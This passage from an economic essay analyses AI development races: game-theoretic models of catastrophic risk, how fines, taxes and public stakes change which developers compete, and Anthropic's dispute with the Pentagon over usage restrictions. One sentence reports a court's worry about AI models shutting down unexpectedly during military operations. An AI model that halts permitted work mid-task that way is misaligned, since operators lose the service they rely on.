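Altman's writing suggests one reason committed people might find it hard to step aside. He wrote in a blog post that Euronews quoted that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. A founder who thinks this way may fear a rival's victory even if the rival is careful, which raises enmity.

A founder can also race without any hostility, out of a belief that the company's own AI would be safer. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the extra incentive this creates a "saviour premium". Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The leader pays I and gets a prize V if the system is safe, which it believes will happen with probability π. A disaster costs both players D, and if one player waits, the other deploys. When they think their systems are equally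 safe, D affects leading and waiting equally, so it drops out of the decision. When a player thinks its own system is safer, its gain from going first is

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Suppose V = 100, I = 60 and D = 1,000, and a player thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. Going first is worth 90 − 60 + 100 = 130 to that player, or 85 if a tax takes half of V. A player who thought both systems were 90% likely to be safe would expect to gain 30 by going first without the tax and to lose 15 with it. The tax therefore stops only the player who doesn't think its own system is safer. The premium for going first with a system believed to be safer also grows with D, so among people who trust themselves more than their rivals, those who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry.

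Tan recommends sharing the prize with the loser, as a windfall clause might. In his model with equal beliefs, giving the loser 20% of the prize deters early deployment as much as taxing the prize at 40%, because sharing makes winning less valuable and losing less bad. An equal split would remove the reason to race in that model, but it wouldn't stop the self-appointed saviour in the example, who would still gain 45 by going first.

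Tan's players are countries, though he cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having justified racing this way. His result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If both players could wait, each could avoid the disaster that the other fears.

### When rivals can slow down together

Tullock's contest model leaves out disasters, and Armstrong and colleagues' race model leaves out budgets. In both, each developer chooses only once, so nobody can reward a rival for slowing down. Both also treat a departing company's researchers and chips as lost, although in reality the remaining developers would hire many of the researchers and buy or rent much of the hardware. Several newer models deal with some of these omissions.

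Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, they can slow to the pace of safety research without a government telling them to, because each expects the other to resume racing if it speeds up first.

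Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the danger is constant once capability passes safety, firms that start level cannot pace each other permanently at a disaster rate below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last. Above 1, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. If the firms' controllers also want to be ahead for its own sake, and this raises the reward for progress from 2 to 3, the two thresholds rise to 1 and 1.5. At a disaster rate of 0.9, firms that could have paced each other would then have to race.

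Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered society's losses as well as their own. So two developers that cared about avoiding disaster might cooperate where two ordinary companies would not. Secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a firm that hides its newest models can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of two countries. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so W works much like enmity. Racing is 85% safe and pausing is completely safe. Suppose the countries start level, a disaster is worth zero to both, and racing raises a country's chance of beating a paused rival from 50% to 73%. If W is below about 0.2, each country prefers to pause even if the other races. Between about 0.2 and 0.47, the countries could settle into either a joint pause or a race, depending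 on what each expects the other to do. Above about 0.47, each would abandon a joint pause. A moderate increase in enmity could therefore have no effect, or it could end cooperation.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, and that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. These calls to slow down are weak evidence of low enmity, because a purely self-interested company can also want a rule that slows its rivals.

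### Fewer developers and smaller budgets

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the effects of both the number of competing laboratories and the size of the prize. In the model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe destroys every laboratory's future value, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the loss. The probability of catastrophe is 75% in the baseline of three laboratories. It falls to 53% with two and rises to 81% with four or five.

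The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as an illustration, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size. Gan's main calculation also assumes that total danger at a given speed is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories can slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

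In the baseline, a laboratory that survives the race has a business worth 1, and the winner gets an extra 3. Cutting the extra 3 to 1 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 48.7%. An ordinary profits tax would not have this effect, because it would take the same percentage of both amounts and leave the winner's extra prize three times as large as the value of the business. An excess-profits tax that fell mostly on the extra prize could slow the race considerably.

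Non-monetary motives change this result. Suppose winning also brings glory worth 1, which isn't taxed. A 50% tax shrinks everything except the glory, so it raises the ratio of the winner's extra reward to the value of the surviving business from 4 to 5, and these developers would race harder. If the untaxed 1 instead comes from avoiding a catastrophe, whoever wins, the tax lowers the ratio of the prize to the value of surviving from 1.5 to 1. Gan finds a 48.7% risk at a ratio of 1, so these developers would slow down.

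One careful developer among eager ones would reduce the risk much less than a whole field of careful ones would. If one of Gan's three laboratories cut its research almost to zero, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the same rule. The race would therefore still be dangerous if a tax left one cautious developer competing with two that wanted power.

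Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into getting ahead. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. A developer that keeps racing at an expected loss is therefore not necessarily ideologically driven.

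The same critical number determines whether taking money away from developers helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggested combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A profits tax that drove out several developers might therefore reduce the danger, but by less than their departure alone would, because the remaining firms would have less money for safety.

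Too few developers can also be a problem. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that rivals may deploy too early because they want a first-mover advantage, or hold back so they can learn from each other's experiments. In the second case, too few firms enter, even judged by the firms' own interests, and a tax that discouraged more of them would make this worse.

How far apart the remaining developers are in the race may matter as much as how many there are. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simple race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's last move, so their choices did not depend only on their appetite for risk. If a tax weakened a stand-alone, mission-driven developer but left a rich technology group well ahead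 of it, the mission-driven developer might take risks it would have refused in a closer race.

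## Which economic levers would still move the developers who remain

The last step in the claim is that governments would find it harder to steer committed developers with money. A developer with a large b will put up with penalties that would make others leave the race. But it may still respond to them, because a company that intends to stay must choose between paying a fine and avoiding it.

### Fines and the developers that stay

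In the running example without a tax, a developer spends 10 for a one-in-five chance of 60, so it expects a profit of 2. If developers could not avoid a regulator's fines, a profit-seeker would quit once the expected fines passed 2, while a developer with b = 3 would quit only once they passed 5.

But developers can avoid most fines by complying. Suppose skipping a safety test brings an expected fine of 4, and the test costs 1. Both developers buy the test, which leaves the profit-seeker with 1 and the committed developer with 4. If the test costs 3 instead, the profit-seeker leaves, because it would lose money whether it paid for the test or the fine. The committed developer stays and complies, because it keeps 2 after buying the test but would keep only 1 after the fine.

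This works only if the committed developer has a use for money, but nearly all do, since money buys computing power. A developer short of cash may even mind a fine more than a rich profit-seeker does. Suppose the two committed developers in the last section's contest each value winning at 150 but can raise only 25. By that section's formula, another dollar of race spending would be worth $1.50 to either of them, so losing a dollar to a fine would hurt by the same amount.

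Rules that cause delay can affect the profit-seeker and the committed developer differently. Suppose the test costs 1 and the delay cuts the developer's chance of winning from 20% to 19%. The profit-seeker loses another 0.6 in expected revenue, for a total loss of 1.6. If the committed developer's b comes from winning, victory is worth 75 to it, and its total loss is 1.75. An expected fine of 1.7 would persuade the profit-seeker, but not the committed developer, to run the test.

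That gap is small because most of the prize is still money. If the controllers valued victory at 240 beyond the money, the test would cost them 4, and the expected fine would have to be two and a half times the one needed for the profit-seeker. The fourth link therefore holds best for rules that slow a developer down, and for people who care far more about winning than about revenue.

### Penalties larger than the company

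A regulator could raise the fine for such people, but raising it beyond what they can pay would add no deterrence. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed cases where a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage and then spend too little on running it safely.

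The same arithmetic applies to a large AI developer. Suppose it has $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $1 billion. A precaution that cost $2 billion and halved the risk would save other people $5 billion on average and the developer $0.5 billion. A profit-seeking developer would not buy it, and setting damages at $10 trillion would not change that decision.

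The companies in Shavell's model care only about their own wealth, so b can change the result. If the developer's controllers would lose it in bankruptcy, and they valued keeping it at another $300 billion, halving the risk would be worth $2 billion to them, just enough to pay for the precaution. But a founder who thinks the dangers are imaginary would still not pay for it.

A profits tax makes the problem slightly worse because it leaves developers with less money to pay damages. Most of the remedies Shavell considers would also change the mix of developers. A government could require minimum assets, but that would keep out people who could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. He gives the example of a chemical plant whose accidents could cost several million dollars but would cost only about $100,000 on average. Requiring its owners to have $2 million would exclude some who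 would willingly pay the $100,000. In AI, such a rule would favour Google over a company like Safe Superintelligence.

Compulsory insurance would let smaller developers enter the market, as long as an insurer would cover them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their precautions and less careful if they can't. Insurers would probably struggle to judge an AI laboratory's precautions.

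Criminal liability doesn't depend on a developer's assets. Someone willing to spend a whole fortune on being first may still fear prison, partly because imprisonment would make it hard to win the race.

### Paying people who share a mission

The best-known economic model of committed workers gives only partial support to the idea that they ignore money. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), describe an employer that can't observe how hard an employee works and so pays a bonus for success. If the employee has no better offer elsewhere, the employer's best choice is

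bonus = (value of success to the employer − value of success to the employee) / 2

or no bonus at all if the employee values success more than the employer does.

Suppose success is worth $600,000 to the employer, and every $100,000 that success is worth to the employee raises the chance of it by ten percentage points. If the employee cares only about money, the employer does best by offering a $300,000 bonus for success, and the employee succeeds 30% of the time. If the employee also values success at $200,000 for its own sake, the best bonus is $200,000, and the employee succeeds 40% of the time. The employer pays a smaller bonus for a higher chance of success, so organisations gain by hiring people who share their aims.

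But adding $100,000 to the bonus would raise either employee's chance of success by ten percentage points. The committed employee needs a smaller bonus but responds just as much to an increase. If developers were like these employees, a fine or a subsidy would still influence what they do.

The remaining developers are harder to move when the money depends on changing their mission. If the employer could raise the value of success to $700,000 by adopting an aim the committed employee doesn't share, it would have to pay a bonus of $350,000. The chance of success would fall to 35%, and the employer's expected gain before fixed wages would drop from $160,000 to $122,500. Besley and Ghatak use this reasoning to explain why organisations with a mission may turn down changes that look financially worthwhile. Outside donors who insist on a new mission can make an organisation less productive in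 the same way.

Researchers should be easy to persuade when a government pays their developer to do what they already want, such as more safety testing. If the government pays for something they think is wrong, the developer may lose more from their resentment or departure than it gains from the payment.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic had the chance to take such a payment in 2026. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company did not allow customers to use its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to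 accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He said the Pentagon had threatened to drop Claude, label the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force it to remove its safeguards. According to the German broadcaster DW, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance. By that account, the two sides disagreed mainly about who sets the limits.

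Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone were at risk. If other customers also left, the total could reach "multiple billions", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic had reason to stress its losses in a lawsuit, so these figures may be too high.

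The courts have split because Hegseth made his two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one as unlawful retaliation. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

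Anthropic's refusal supports the fourth link, since it kept two restrictions on how customers use its product despite the threat of losing billions. But it was holding out for caution, so anyone who worries that money can't sway committed developers has to allow that it can't sway a careful one either. Hegseth would answer that a private company should not overrule an elected government on lawful military operations, and people who agree will see the episode as a warning.

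The refusal also cost Anthropic less than the court filings might suggest. On 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to Booth. The dispute also didn't prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November. Giving way might also have upset its staff, as Besley and Ghatak's model would predict. So the dispute doesn't reliably show how much money the company would give up for its principles.

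Anthropic kept a restriction that lost it customers, but in the same month it dropped its promise to pause if its protections fell behind. Keeping that promise might have meant losing its place in the race. The delay example suggests that a developer with a large b that depends on winning would behave this way.

### Fines in Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since August 2026, so developers have so far responded mostly to the threat of fines.

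Developers' motives don't reliably predict how they respond to regulation. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies a simple way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most formal commitments to a mission, signed all of it, as did Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although it still has to obey the law. xAI and Meta are each firmly controlled by a founder, which may matter more than a mission, though both also had commercial objections to the code.

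A fine of 3% of Meta's revenue would be about $6 billion, less than half of what Zuckerberg let the company's virtual-reality division lose in 2022. It would probably change his mind about a safety report, but probably not about building the next model.

American state laws carry much smaller penalties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, signed a few months later, allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI's adjusted losses in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes. If these laws work, it is because the duties cost little to meet and a public violation would embarrass a company in front of its customers. A developer with no customers has less to fear from such embarrassment.

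### How different taxes change the mix

A tax can change which developers race, how hard the remaining ones race, or both. The table applies several tax designs to the running example, assuming that computing makes up 6 of the total cost of 10 and that losing half the votes would halve b.

| Design | Profit-seeker's expected gain | Gain with b = 3 | Cost to the developer of another dollar of computing |
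| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 2.0 | 5.0 | $1.00 |
| 40% profits tax, no loss relief | −2.0 | 1.0 | $0.92 |
| 40% profits tax, full loss relief | 1.2 | 4.2 | $0.60 |
| 20% revenue tax | −0.4 | 2.6 | $1.00 |
| 40% compute tax | −0.4 | 2.6 | $1.40 |
| 50% public stake without votes | −4.0 | −1.0 | $1.00 |
| 50% public stake with votes | −4.0 | −2.5 | $1.00 |
| 40% profits tax without loss relief, cut to 20% for developers that spend 1 more on safety | −1.0 | 2.0 | $0.96 |

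Any levy that takes more than the expected profit drives out profit-seeking developers, so the revenue tax and the compute tax shift the mix of developers in the same way as a profits tax without loss relief. Of the designs here, only the compute tax also makes racing more expensive for the developers that stay, whatever their motive (last column).

The earlier contest between two profit-seekers and two committed developers shows this more clearly. A 50% tax on all race spending would cut the total from 90 to 60. Every developer would reduce its effort by a third and none would drop out, so the mix would stay the same, whereas the 50% profits tax drove out both profit-seekers. In practice, a high enough compute tax would drive some developers out, as in the table, because they can't shrink their training runs indefinitely and still compete. Developers would also replace some taxed computing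 with untaxed researchers.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a compute tax would raise costs throughout the economy, hold back productivity, and move AI development abroad without slowing it globally. It notes that companies are already looking for data-centre sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

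This second objection is strong against a tax on American data centres alone, because the tax slows nobody if developers can train the same models in another country. But some developers might be less willing to move than others. Amodei's statement describes using AI to defend the United States and other democracies as existentially important, and someone who believes that would presumably have reasons beyond money not to move to the Gulf. A tax on where companies train their models could therefore drive developers motivated by profit abroad first, leaving those motivated by patriotism to pay it.

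Taxes on revenue are hardest on developers with thin margins. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% of one company's net income and 200% of another's. For example, a company with revenue of 100 and costs of 90 would owe 4 on a profit of 10, while one with the same revenue and costs of 98 would owe 4 on a profit of 2.

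At the 3% starting rate in Casar's bill, Anthropic would have owed about $510 million on its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which would have nearly doubled its operating loss. A developer with no sales would owe nothing, so a revenue tax favours those whose backers will wait years for a product. These are often the developers with the grandest aims. The tax also gives every developer a reason to keep its best models for its own research instead of selling access to them.

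Lautz and colleagues also object to denying data centres bonus depreciation. They estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years on a conventional basis, but mostly by collecting tax earlier, so it would lose revenue each year from 2034. As for the mix of developers, the change would remove an advantage that Google and Meta have and stand-alone developers can't use directly, though the cloud companies would pass some of the cost on to stand-alone developers in higher rents.

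One recommendation is to let companies deduct their investment in full and tax the resulting profits. This is good advice if the aim is to raise money without discouraging investment. But because the tax leaves investment alone, it would do little to slow an AI race, and combined with full loss relief it would subsidise developers willing to lose money.

A public stake with voting rights is the only tax in the table that directly reduces b. A founder with b = 5 would stay after giving up half the shares without votes, since 5 − 4 leaves 1. If the founder also gave up half the votes and b fell to 2.5, the founder would leave. A founder whose mission was public safety might lose much less of b by sharing control with the public.

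In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed the idea behind Sanders's bill and called for the public to have board seats so that it can block harmful decisions. They report that OpenAI's chief executive told Sanders he agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not with 50%, and that he and President Trump later spoke of a voluntary arrangement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such an arrangement to give the public stock without votes. If they are right, it would take money from the owners but leave their power intact, which a developer racing for power should find an attractive compromise. Even voting stock would not always give the public much say. At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes all the others on most matters, so the board seats would matter more than the stock.

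Tying tax rates to safety can change developers' behaviour regardless of who leaves. In the last row of the table, the committed developer does better by spending 1 on safety and paying the lower rate than by skimping and paying 40%. The profit-seeker would make the same choice if it had to stay, but it leaves either way. A lower rate is worth little to companies that don't expect profits, so a credit that the government pays out in cash would reach more of today's developers. A cash credit of 1 would also put the careful developer in an earlier example on equal terms with its rival. That developer spent 11 instead of 10, so a lower tax rate was enough to make it leave.

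Warner's bill already includes an environmental version of this idea: data centres with a gold or platinum certificate for green design would keep their deduction. Lautz and colleagues assume in their main estimate that only 10% of affected data centres would have one. A safety certificate might attract more interest if it were worth more, but somebody would first have to decide which precautions make a model safe.

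### Limits that don't depend on the wish for profit

A legal limit works differently from all of these taxes. A government can forbid training runs above a certain size, require a test before release, or order a company to stop. Committed developers and profit-seekers both have to obey, because officials can close their data centres and prosecute their managers.

A limit that applies to everyone also removes much of the difference between the two kinds of developer. In the delay example, the safety test cost the committed developer more because only that developer was delayed. If every rival must run the same test and loses the same amount of time, nobody's chance of winning falls, and the test costs each of them 1. Anthropic's complaint that it would fall behind if it paused alone would not apply, at least among companies under the same law.

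Shavell thought direct regulation could help where liability fails because companies have too few assets to pay damages, but he saw two weaknesses in it. First, it depends on the regulator's ability to write sensible rules, which is a serious concern in a field where the technology changes every few months. Second, a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so too many companies may take part in the activity. A government could address the second weakness by combining legal limits with a tax.

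Direct orders can move a developer with a mission. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention government directives in 2026 that forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly. They see this as a warning about unpredictable official power, and would prefer a written law with an independent commission. The Pentagon dispute gives some reason for their concern. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get a developer's safeguards removed.
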